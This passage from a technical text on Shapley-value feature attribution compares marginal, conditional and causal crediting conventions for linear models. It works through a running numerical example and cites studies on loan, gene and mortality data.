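A more practical argument is that anyone with access to the model can check the credit. In a linear model, resetting input $i$ to its average while holding the other inputs fixed lowers the output by exactly $\phi_i$. In the running example, resetting $x_1$ lowers the prediction from 8 to 6, a drop of 2, and resetting $x_2$ from 3 to 0 instead lowers it from 8 to 2, a drop of 6. If a temperature sensor fails and the system substitutes the average, an engineer needs to know this drop. The partial-credit split (3 and 5) and the full-credit split (4 and 4) give the wrong value for both inputs.

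Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested this use of the credits on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default. This model is linear in the log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment), so the formula above applies on that scale. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by marginal Shapley value and, separately, by conditional Shapley value. They then reset up to ten inputs to their averages, in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted log odds had fallen after each reset. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking. Chen, Janizek and colleagues explain that conditional values spread credit to correlated inputs that the model may not use, and resetting an unused input doesn't change the output.

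The design nearly guarantees this result. An input's marginal credit equals the drop in log-odds from resetting it. If inputs are reset in order from the largest positive credit down, no other order can produce a larger total drop in log-odds after any given number of resets. The conditional values therefore couldn't have done better in this experiment, though the results do suggest that on real loan data they differ from the coefficients enough to matter.

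The marginal credits are also an incomplete guide to what an applicant should change. One reason is that the inputs include age, which nobody can reset. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using a baseline case that matches the applicant on everything unchangeable, so that those inputs get zero credit. The other reason is that each reset changes one number alone, whereas paying off a debt can change several. The credits correctly describe the effect of editing one number on the application form, but may be wrong about the result of the applicant's next application.

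### Upstream causes disappear

In the bicycle example, season has a coefficient of zero, so its marginal credit is zero every day, and temperature gets all the credit for winter's effect. The strong dummy axiom requires season's credit to be zero, so the axiom's supporters and critics cite the same result. Changing the running model to $f=2x_2$ likewise gives $X_1$ a credit of 0 and $X_2$ a credit of 6, even though setting $X_1$ to 2 in the world would raise the expected prediction by 2.

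Janzing and colleagues, who distinguish a program's inputs from the real features, would regard the zero as correct. Chen, Covert and colleagues state that interpreting the same number as a claim about the world requires a causal diagram with no links between the inputs. That diagram is wrong in the running example, so the zero is off by the whole mediated effect.

The omission matters most when someone has removed an input on purpose. If a lender deletes a protected attribute from its model, the attribute's marginal credit is zero by construction. But as Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out, a linear model can still depend on the excluded attribute implicitly, through inputs correlated with it. The zero credit therefore shows only that the attribute was deleted, not whether deleting it changed who gets a loan.

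Aas and colleagues go further and warn that methods that assume independence can give very wrong explanations, even of a simple linear model. They treat the conditional Shapley value as the truth and the marginal one as an approximation to it, and by that standard they are right. But for an analyst who wants direct effects, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is exact.

### The objection from impossible inputs

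To find $v(\{1\})$, the marginal method combines $x_1=2$ with values of $X_2$ from the whole data set. Some of these combinations rarely occur. Cases with $x_1=2$ have an average $X_2$ of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so $x_2=-2$ lies about 3.5 standard deviations below that average. With stronger dependence, many combinations are impossible. Critics object that the credits then depend on the model's output for inputs where no data constrained it.

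Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, works through a case where this does real damage. One input, $U$, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The other, $W$, is 1 when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The model is a line that bends at zero, for example

$$f(u,w)=u+2uw,$$

which has slope 1 below zero and slope 3 above. A negative $u$ with $w=1$ cannot occur, but the marginal method evaluates the model there anyway. A fitted regression continues its straight lines into that region, while Rozenfeld's decision tree, which splits on $W$ first, continues with a constant. The two models agree on every input that can occur. For $u=-2$ both predict −2, against an average of 0.80. Putting these coefficients into his formulas gives:

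| Model | Credit to $U$ | Credit to $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | −3.40 | 0.60 |
| Decision tree | −1.70 | −1.10 |

The credit to $W$ changes sign because of the models' behaviour in a region that contains no data.

This cannot happen in a model that is linear everywhere. The average still includes outputs at unusual input combinations, but it equals the output at a single point. In the running example, $v(\{1\})$ is $f(2,0)=2$. If the correlation rose to 0.99, the point $(2,0)$ would lie 14 standard deviations from anything expected, but the same coefficients would still apply there. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly concede that, in tests that delete inputs, unnatural cases are less of a concern for linear and logistic models because removing an input doesn't cause strange interactions.

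The protection covers only models that are linear in the inputs receiving credit. Rozenfeld's regression is linear if the product $uw$ counts as a separate column, but that column can't change unless $u$ or $w$ does. Even when a model is linear in its inputs, its coefficients have to be estimated from data. If the data contain almost no cases in which $X_1$ is high and $X_2$ is average, they provide little evidence about how to divide the prediction for such a case between the two inputs.

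### Near-duplicate inputs

Suppose that the link slope in the running example rises to 0.99 while both variances stay at 1, so that $X_2$ is almost a copy of $X_1$. Three analysts fit models with coefficients $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$. The predictions of the first two typically differ by about 0.4, which is small beside their standard deviation of 3, and the third lies halfway between them. Noisy data might not show which is best. For a case with $x_1=x_2=2$:

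| Coefficients | Prediction | Direct credit to $X_1$ | Direct credit to $X_2$ | Total effect of $X_1$ per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| $(0,3)$ | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.97 |
| $(1.5,1.5)$ | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.985 |

The direct credit to $X_1$ can be anything from nothing to everything, while its total effect, $\beta_1+0.99\beta_2$, barely moves.

The row an analyst ends up in may depend on the regression penalty. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 4.5 for the even split and 9 for the other two, so it favours the even split. Lasso tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues note, whereas the Elastic Net, which combines the two penalties, spreads the coefficients out. Analysts sometimes make the choice before fitting the model. When Rozenfeld modelled French motor insurance claims, he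 found area code and population density so highly correlated that he kept only area, so density could get no direct credit, whatever its role in causing accidents.

Each set of credits is nevertheless correct for its own model. If the source of $X_2$ fails and the system substitutes the average, the first model's prediction doesn't change, the second's falls by 6 and the third's by 3. Someone who maintains one of these models needs to know how much its prediction would change. The instability becomes a problem when someone treats the credits from a single fit as evidence about which input matters in the world.

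The last column stays steady across the three models only if $X_1$ affects $X_2$. If a hidden common cause produced the correlation instead, the total effect of $X_1$ would be just its coefficient, which is 3, 0 or 1.5 depending on the model. The total effect of $X_2$ varies even if $X_1$ does affect it, and is 0, 3 or 1.5 in the three models.

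## Sharing credit by correlation

The conditional Shapley value avoids the instability of direct credit between near-duplicate inputs by letting correlated inputs share credit. Its value function is the expected prediction given the known inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

This requires the joint distribution of the inputs but no causal diagram. Some papers call the resulting credits "observational" or "on-manifold".

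### Two inputs

Measure both inputs from their averages. Let $\hat x_2$ be the value of $X_2$ that one would expect after seeing only $x_1$, and $\hat x_1$ the value of $X_1$ that one would expect after seeing only $x_2$. Then $v(\{1\})=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2\hat x_2$ and $v(\{2\})=\beta_1\hat x_1+\beta_2x_2$, and the two-input Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1-\tfrac12\beta_1\hat x_1+\tfrac12\beta_2\hat x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2-\tfrac12\beta_2\hat x_2+\tfrac12\beta_1\hat x_1.$$

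Each input starts with its direct effect. It then loses half of the direct effect that the other input predicts for it, and gains half of the direct effect that it predicts for the other input.

In the running example, the correlation of 0.5 gives $\hat x_2=1$ and $\hat x_1=1.5$. $X_1$ starts with 2, loses 0.75 and gains 1. $X_2$ starts with 6, loses 1 and gains 0.75. Averaging over the two orders gives the same result:

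| Order | Credit to $X_1$ | Credit to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ first | 4 | 4 |
| $X_2$ first | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Average | 2.25 | 5.75 |

The 1 unit that moves from $X_2$ to $X_1$ is half of the mediated effect, the same share that the causal Shapley value gives. The 0.75 that moves from $X_1$ to $X_2$ has no causal counterpart. $X_2$ receives it because a high $X_2$ is evidence of a high $X_1$, even though $X_2$ is an effect of $X_1$ and changing it would leave $X_1$ unchanged. In a rental model with a nonzero coefficient for season, temperature would get some credit for the season's direct effect in the same way, since a cold day suggests winter.

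The first two rows are also the full-credit splits for the two possible directions of the arrow, so the table is a numerical example of Rozenfeld's averaging result.

The credit to $X_1$ is 2.25, slightly above its direct effect of 2. The extra 0.25 is the net result of two transfers in opposite directions, one of which depends on $x_2$, rather than a small share of the mediated effect. With $x_2=4$ the transfers would cancel and $X_1$ would get exactly 2, although its mediated effect would be unchanged.

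Sharing does solve the near-duplicate problem. These are the three fits from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.99 and $x_1=x_2=2$:

| Coefficients | Direct credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 6 and 0 | 3.03 and 2.97 |
| $(0,3)$ | 0 and 6 | 2.97 and 3.03 |
| $(1.5,1.5)$ | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

All three models now have nearly the same credits. The drawback is that $X_2$ gets almost half the credit in the first model, which does not use it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same kind of model, $f=X_1$, to explain that the conditional value measures how much the prediction depends on the information an input carries, whether or not the formula uses that input. The paper mainly uses conditional values for this purpose.

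### More than two inputs

If the inputs are jointly normal with averages $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected values of the missing inputs are

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S]=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S).$$

Here $\Sigma_{SS}$ contains the covariances among the known inputs, and $\Sigma_{\bar SS}$ contains those between the missing and known inputs. Because the model is linear, inserting these expected values into it gives $v(S)$ exactly. However, the Shapley value requires $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets, which means 1,024 subsets for ten inputs and 1,048,576 for twenty. Chen, Janizek and colleagues put the total computation at the order of $n^3\,2^n$.

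They also found a way to pay that cost only once. In slightly simplified notation, the credits have the form

$$\phi_i=\beta\,T_i\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\beta$ is the row of coefficients and the matrix $T_i$ depends only on the covariances. After computing $T_i$, an analyst can explain any number of cases with a few multiplications. In the running example,

$$\phi_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.25\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}=2.25.$$

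One can also estimate $T_i$ from a random sample of orders. In their simulations with three inputs, the estimate took longer to settle as the correlation rose, because an input's contribution then depends more on its place in the order.

Regressing the model's output on the inputs in $S$ alone also gives an estimate of $v(S)$, namely the fitted value. In the running example, the slope is 2 on $X_1$ alone and 2.5 on $X_2$ alone, which again gives 4 and 7.5. Aanes (2025), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, fits all $2^n$ regressions jointly with sparse matrix methods. In one case study, he fitted over two million regressions, about as many as 21 inputs require, in minutes. He reports that fitting them one after another with the *shapr* package took hours in his tests. Exact credits are therefore practical for around twenty inputs.

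Inputs that are not jointly normal are harder to handle because their conditional averages need not be linear. Averaging over matching cases rarely works because, as Chen, Covert and colleagues point out, a data set may contain hardly anyone who is exactly 5.879 feet tall. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead estimates the conditional averages with large pretrained models for tabular data. Any estimator's error is difficult to measure on real data because nobody knows the true conditional averages.

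### An unused input in a mortality model

Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested conditional credit on American health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI among the inputs to be explained, its marginal credit was zero, but its conditional credit was substantial and the conditional credits of the other inputs shrank.

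They suggest using this to detect a model's hidden reliance on a deleted protected attribute, but add that a simple correlation analysis could also find the inputs that stand in for it.

The experiment also shows a weakness of conditional credits. Adding BMI to the list of inputs changed the other credits, even though the model stayed the same. Adding trouser size could shrink them again. The method doesn't determine when to stop adding inputs, so a conditional credit has meaning only relative to the chosen list. Marginal credits don't have this problem, because an input the model doesn't use gets zero credit and leaves the other credits unchanged.

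### Finding the right genes

The second study by Chen, Janizek and colleagues is the best evidence for conditional credit. They took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso regression and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, and both did better than chance.

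A likely reason is that Lasso tends to keep only one input from a correlated group. If it keeps a non-causal gene and drops the causal one, the causal gene gets zero marginal credit and ties with every other dropped gene. Conditional credit moves the causal gene up the list because it is correlated with the gene Lasso kept. It also moves a non-causal gene up whenever Lasso keeps the causal gene correlated with it. The method therefore finds promising groups of genes rather than single causes, which still helps a laboratory choose genes for further tests.

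The researchers then compared marginal rankings from two regressions. They found more of the 40 genes with Elastic Net, which spreads coefficients over correlated inputs, than with Lasso. They judged this approach about as effective as Lasso with conditional values. Estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For a linear model, then, changing the penalty gives much of the benefit of conditional values while keeping the simple formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$.

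### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues drew on the gene study and their loan experiment to derive a rule that many later papers repeat. They recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model", for explaining a particular model, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", for learning about the process behind the data.

The first half of the rule holds up well for linear models. The second half combines two goals, because data can be informative about an outcome without showing what causes it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a simple example in which the two come apart. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

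$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+\text{noise}.$$

$C$ is the carbohydrate intake, with average 60 and standard deviation 25. $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and the noise has standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become dependent once the reading is known. If the reading is 134, Bayes' rule gives a probability of diabetes of about 57% for a patient with an average intake and about 2% for a patient with an intake of 85, because the larger breakfast accounts for most of the high reading.

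A good predictor should therefore use $C$. Once $G$ is known, learning that breakfast was large lowers the predicted risk, so a high $C$ tends to get negative conditional credit. This credit correctly describes the information in the data, but anyone who reads it causally will wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose intervening on the other inputs instead of observing them. Setting $G$ by intervention cuts its link to breakfast and diabetes, and the credit for $C$ becomes zero. Their method requires a causal diagram that includes the outcome.

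An input like $C$ improves predictions by removing noise from another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a linear version. The first input is a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1=z+\eta$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2=\eta$. The model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. Suppose the signal is 1 and the disturbance is −1, so that $x_1=0$, $x_2=-1$ and the prediction is 1. If the signal is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the disturbance is symmetric around zero, neither value alone helps predict the signal, and the conditional credits are 0.5 each. The marginal credits are 0 and 1, so all the credit goes to an input that is unrelated to the outcome. Switching from conditional to marginal values therefore doesn't help someone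 who wants to learn how the inputs relate to the outcome in the world.

This problem didn't arise in the gene study because the researchers built the drug response directly from the genes, so no gene was a consequence of the response the way glucose is a consequence of diabetes. In real biological data, a gene's activity could be a consequence of the disease.

### How age came to look protective

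Sharing credit by correlation can also reverse the sign of an input's credit. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021), which proposes crediting the links of a causal diagram, reports such a case in nutrition survey data. The model predicted the risk of death from 18 measurements on 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old reference person, age got a marginal credit of 0.10 but a conditional credit of −0.26, as if the five extra years had lowered the risk.

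The reversal comes from the orders in which age enters late. The 40-year-old had a serum magnesium level of 1.19, and people with that level tend to be older than 40. If magnesium enters first, the expected age rises above 40, so the predicted risk falls when the actual age enters. This drop does not occur in orders where age enters before magnesium. Averaged over all orders, the drops outweighed the increases, while magnesium's credit rose from 0.02 to 0.20.

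Their model was an ensemble of decision trees, but the same reversal can happen in the running example. Take $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=1$. The direct and mediated effects of $X_1$ are both $+0.1$. When $X_1$ enters first, the expected prediction rises by 0.2. When it enters second, the expected prediction falls by 0.4, because the expected value of $X_1$ given $x_2=1$ is 0.5 and its actual value is only 0.1. The average of the two changes is $-0.1$.

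This is correct as a statement about information, since $x_1$ is lower than the other input suggested. Similarly, the 40-year-old is younger than her blood values would suggest. But few readers of a chart showing age at −0.26 will interpret it that way. Wang and colleagues used a single reference person for the published credits, and report that the qualitative results also held in an example that averaged over 100 reference people.

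### Reporting two parts of the credit

One response is to keep the conditional value but show its components. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, consider a model $f=X_1$ with two correlated inputs in two imagined settings. In a court, $X_1$ is a record of reoffending and $X_2$ is race, and the defendant should learn that the formula does not use race. In a hospital, $X_1$ is a high heart rate and $X_2$ is obesity, and the patient should learn that losing weight could reduce the predicted risk of a heart attack.

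Their method splits each step in an order into two. First, input $i$ takes its actual value while the expectations for the remaining inputs stay as they were. The resulting change is the model part. Then the expectations for the remaining inputs adjust to the new information, and the further change is the dependence part. For two inputs, averaging over both orders gives

$$\phi_1=\underbrace{\beta_1\bigl(x_1-\tfrac12\hat x_1\bigr)}_{\text{model part}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\beta_2\hat x_2}_{\text{dependence part}}.$$

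| Input | Model part | Dependence part | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| $X_2$ | 5 | 0.75 | 5.75 |
| Sum | 6.25 | 1.75 | 8 |

Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that neither part adds up to 8 on its own, but the split shows the two transfers. Someone who knows that $X_1$ causes $X_2$ can see that the dependence part of 1 follows the causal direction and the 0.75 goes against it.

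The model part is less useful than its name suggests, because it differs from the marginal credits of 2 and 6. With $f=x_1$ and the values of the running example, the unused $X_2$ correctly gets a model part of zero, but $X_1$ gets only 1.25 of the 2 units. The court wanted the whole prediction attributed to $X_1$, which is what the marginal value gives. The hospital's reading requires obesity to affect heart rate, but the dependence part would be the same if a high heart rate caused obesity instead. Michiels and colleagues prefer causal relations in principle, but use correlations because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

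They also dispute the labels in the model-or-data rule. Conditional values average the output of a fitted model, so in their view the values are true to both the model and the data. This seems right, and it means a badly fitted model will also distort the conditional credits.

### Changing the weights

Kwon and Zou (2022) accept in *WeightedSHAP* that credit should measure information, but object to weighting early and late contributions equally. They judge an input by how well it recovers the prediction when only that input is known. In the running example, knowing $x_2$ alone gives an estimate of 7.5, an error of 0.5, while knowing $x_1$ alone gives 4, an error of 4. The Shapley value also ranks $X_2$ first here.

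The input that alone gives the closer estimate of the prediction can receive the smaller conditional credit in absolute value. With $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-0.4$, the prediction is 0.2. Knowing only $x_1$ gives an estimate of 2, and knowing only $x_2$ gives −1, which is closer. But the conditional credits are 1.6 for $X_1$ and −1.4 for $X_2$, so $X_1$'s is larger in absolute value. Kwon and Zou mapped such cases for two linear models at correlations of 0.2 and 0.6, and found that they become more common as the correlation rises.

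Their analysis rests on a closed form. Let $\Delta_j(x_i)$ be the average contribution of input $i$ when it is the $j$th to enter. For a linear model whose inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and form independent clusters with equal correlations within each, they prove that

$$\Delta_j(x_i)=x^{\mathsf T}H(i,j)\,\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is now a column and $H(i,j)$ is an explicit matrix that depends on the clusters and correlations but not on the case. They used it with 100 inputs, where nobody could enumerate the subsets. With two inputs of equal variance, it reduces to

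$$\Delta_1(x_1)=(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)\,x_1,\qquad \Delta_2(x_1)=\beta_1(x_1-\rho x_2),$$

with $\rho$ the correlation. In the running example these are 4 and 0.5, the two numbers that the Shapley value averages to get 2.25.

WeightedSHAP replaces the equal average with weights learned from the data. If the first position gets weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the two credits in the running example add up to $4.5+7w$, which equals 8 only when $w=0.5$, so any other weighting gives up additivity. On several real data sets, the inputs that WeightedSHAP ranked highest recovered the predictions better than the Shapley value's top inputs did. That isn't surprising for a method that can adjust its weights, but it is useful to someone who needs a short list of informative inputs. The new weights don't help divide the 8 units between causes, because every $\Delta_j$ still comes from correlations.

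### The choice in current practice

Recent papers disagree about which convention is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to the marginal version. That paper accepts that marginal values answer a legitimate causal question about the prediction function, but favors conditional values because marginal ones can inflate the importance of correlated inputs. It also develops a method for computing confidence intervals with established guarantees, which existing packages for conditional importance do not provide. Such intervals would measure the sampling error in a conditional credit, but wouldn't show whether the credit followed a causal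 arrow.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the value function as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis, and matches each value function to a question. It describes conditional values as measuring predictive importance under the observed data. This claim is narrower and safer than "true to the data", and it fits the breakfast and age examples.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still repeats the older rule for fairness audits, but it swaps the supporters of the two versions. Aas and colleagues argued for the conditional version, and Sundararajan and Najmi argued for the marginal one.

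Ignoring the correlations may make the credits easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) audited Shapley methods with professional analysts, who rated a variant that draws every missing input independently as the clearest. According to the audit, this variant also makes unrealistic input combinations more common. For a linear model, however, it gives the same credits as the marginal method.

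Sometimes a paper defines one version of the credits and computes another. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) define credits by conditional expectations, then approximate them with DeepExplainer on a biomedical data set in which they had found several groups of highly correlated inputs. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify the method behind DeepExplainer as marginal. In the running example, the conditional definition would give 2.25 and 5.75, while DeepExplainer would return 2 and 6.

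## Using causal order to give full or partial credit

Conditional Shapley values split the 8 units into 2.25 and 5.75. This split is the net result of two transfers, one along the causal arrow and one against it. An analyst who knows that $X_1$ causes $X_2$ can remove the second transfer in two ways. One is to average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. The other is to keep every order but treat a known input as set by someone rather than observed. Heskes and colleagues point out that an analyst can use either method alone or both together.

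In the running example, the expected prediction with only $X_1$ known is 4, whether one sets it or observes it. With only $X_2$ known, it is 6 after setting and 7.5 after observing. The credits to $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then:

| Orders | Known inputs set | Known inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cause first | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Effect first | 2 and 6 | 0.5 and 7.5 |
| Average of both | 3 and 5 | 2.25 and 5.75 |

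In the cause-first row, $X_1$ gets full credit for the mediated effect whether the inputs are set or observed. Averaging both orders with the inputs set gives it half that credit, which is the symmetric causal Shapley value. With the effect first and the inputs set, $X_1$ gets credit only for its direct effect, as it does under the marginal method. With the effect first and the inputs observed, it gets even less, because the expected value of $X_1$ given $x_2=3$ is already 1.5 and $X_1$ gets credit only for the remaining 0.5.

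### Weighting the orders

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, replaced the equal average over orders with weights $w(\pi)$ that the analyst chooses:

$$\phi_i=\sum_\pi w(\pi)\bigl[v(\text{inputs up to and including }i)-v(\text{inputs before }i)\bigr].$$

Any weights that are not negative and add up to 1 preserve efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. Only symmetry goes.

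Their argument against symmetry concerns redundant inputs. Suppose that $X_2$ in the running example were an exact copy of $X_1$, and that both equaled 2, so the prediction was 6. The conditional value gives each input 3, although $X_2$ gets its value from $X_1$. Putting the cause first gives $X_1$ all 6 and $X_2$ 0. Setting the inputs without restricting the orders gives $X_1$ 4 and $X_2$ 2, because we can still set $X_2$ to 2 while $X_1$ stays at its average.

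Frye and colleagues describe two weightings. The distal weighting gives equal weight to all orders in which known causes precede their effects, and no weight to the rest. The proximate weighting instead gives equal weight to the orders in which effects precede their known causes. Both can be used with an incomplete causal diagram. If we know only that age comes before everything else, the distal weighting puts age first and averages equally over the orders of the remaining inputs. With no causal knowledge, both reduce to the ordinary Shapley value.

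Frye and colleagues always treat inputs as observed rather than set. This usually makes no difference for the distal weighting, because Heskes and colleagues prove that setting and observing give the same cause-first credits unless a hidden common cause links inputs that share a place in the order. It does matter for the proximate weighting. Putting effects first to isolate direct effects gives $X_1$ a credit of 0.5 under Frye and colleagues' value function, although its direct effect is 2.

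In a linear model with linear links and a complete causal order, the cause-first credit has a simple form. If $\tau_i$ is the total effect of input $i$ per unit, then

$$\phi_i=\tau_i\,\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid\text{its direct causes}]\bigr).$$

Each input's credit is its total effect multiplied by the part of its value that its causes don't explain. For $X_1$ this is $2\times(2-0)=4$, and for $X_2$ it is $2\times(3-1)=4$. Alwin and Hauser's sequence of regressions gives the same split.

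Rozenfeld found a way to get cause-first credits with little computation when the cause takes only a few values. He groups the cases by the value of the cause, computes marginal credits within each group, and then credits the cause with the group's average prediction minus a common reference value. With the overall average as the reference, this gives the exact cause-first credits in the running example. Cases with $x_1=2$ have an average prediction of 4, so $X_1$ gets 4, and $X_2$ gets $2\times(3-1)=4$. Rozenfeld tried the method on a model of French motor insurance claims, treating the driver's age as a cause of the bonus-malus score, a rating that reflects the driver's claims history. The standard marginal method gave age negative credit for drivers between 30 and 40, which was not evident in the grouped version.

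Putting effects first is useful in discrimination audits. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women got in, only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In a second data set, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record, making the rates 64% and 36%. The admission rates are nearly the same in both cases, but when department entered before gender, gender's credit (averaged over the data) vanished only for the model trained on the first data set. The appendix's formulas, as printed, would admit more women than men, so the department probabilities seem to be swapped, but this doesn't affect the test.

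For a linear model that uses only gender and department, the same test amounts to checking whether gender's coefficient $\beta_1$ is zero. Gender's credit after department is $\beta_1(x_1-\hat x_1)$, where $\hat x_1$ is the expected value of $x_1$ given department alone. Unless department completely determines gender, this credit is zero in every case only if $\beta_1=0$.

### Splitting each credit into direct and indirect parts

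Heskes and colleagues divide every step in an order into the same two parts as Michiels and colleagues, but with the known inputs set instead of observed. The direct part comes from the input's own change, and the indirect part from the adjustment in the inputs that have not yet entered. If $S$ contains the inputs that came before $i$, the contribution in a linear model is

$$\phi_i(\pi)=\underbrace{\beta_i\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid do(x_S)]\bigr)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k\text{ after }i}\beta_k\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_k\mid do(x_S,x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[X_k\mid do(x_S)]\bigr)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

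When $X_1$ enters first in the running example, its direct part is $1\times(2-0)=2$ and its indirect part is $2\times(1-0)=2$. When it enters second, its direct part is again 2, but its indirect part is 0 because no inputs remain that could respond. Averaging over the two orders gives a direct part of 2 and an indirect part of 1.

| Credit | $X_1$ direct | $X_1$ indirect | $X_2$ direct | $X_2$ indirect |
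|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Symmetric causal | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric causal | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Symmetric conditional | 1.25 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 |

The conditional row repeats Michiels and colleagues' model and dependence parts.

In the first three rows, the direct part for $X_1$ is always its direct effect, and the indirect part is none, half or all of the mediated effect. The label "direct" fits $X_2$ less well. Its direct effect is 6 throughout, but its direct part falls to 5 or 4 because, in orders where $X_1$ comes first, the change in $X_2$ is measured from the expected value of 1 instead of the average of 0.

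### Results under the four structures

To compare conventions, Heskes and colleagues used a model that ignores the first input, $f=\beta x_2$, under the four structures that can produce the same correlation. $X_1$ then has no direct effect, and three patterns of credit are possible:

- Direct only: $\phi_1=0$ and $\phi_2=\beta x_2$.
- Evenly split: $\phi_1=\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ and $\phi_2=\beta x_2-\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$.
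- Root cause: $\phi_1=\alpha\beta x_1$ and $\phi_2=\beta x_2-\alpha\beta x_1$.

With $\beta=2$ and the values of the running example, the credits are 0 and 6, 1 and 5, or 2 and 4. A co-author of the study, Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, lays out which pattern each convention produces:

| Credit | Chain | Fork | Hidden common cause | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only |
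| Symmetric conditional | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Asymmetric conditional | Root cause | Direct only | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| Symmetric causal | Evenly split | Direct only | Direct only | Evenly split |
| Asymmetric causal | Root cause | Direct only | Direct only | Evenly split |

The marginal and symmetric conditional values don't depend on the causal structure. The asymmetric conditional value depends on the causal arrows but doesn't distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence. Neither structure puts one input before the other, so the method uses both orders, and in both cases observing $X_1$ shifts the expected $X_2$. If obesity and sleep apnea share only a genetic cause, this method wrongly credits obesity with part of sleep apnea's effect on a patient's sleep.

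The fork column looks simple only because the model ignores $X_1$. In a fork $X_2$ causes $X_1$, so once $X_1$ has a coefficient, $X_2$ has a mediated effect of its own. These are the credits to $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the full running model, $f=x_1+2x_2$:

| Credit | Chain | Fork | Hidden common cause | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Symmetric conditional | 2.25 and 5.75 | 2.25 and 5.75 | 2.25 and 5.75 | 2.25 and 5.75 |
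| Asymmetric conditional | 4 and 4 | 0.5 and 7.5 | 2.25 and 5.75 | 2.25 and 5.75 |
| Symmetric causal | 3 and 5 | 1.25 and 6.75 | 2 and 6 | 2.25 and 5.75 |
| Asymmetric causal | 4 and 4 | 0.5 and 7.5 | 2 and 6 | 2.25 and 5.75 |

Getting the arrow backwards moves the cause-first credit of $X_1$ by 3.5 units and the symmetric causal credit by 1.75.

### The share is one half only with one mediator

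"Partial credit" has meant half so far because the mediated path in the running example has one mediator. Suppose an analyst adds a third input $M$ that lies between $X_1$ and $X_2$:

$$M=X_1+\text{noise},\qquad X_2=0.5\,M+\text{noise}.$$

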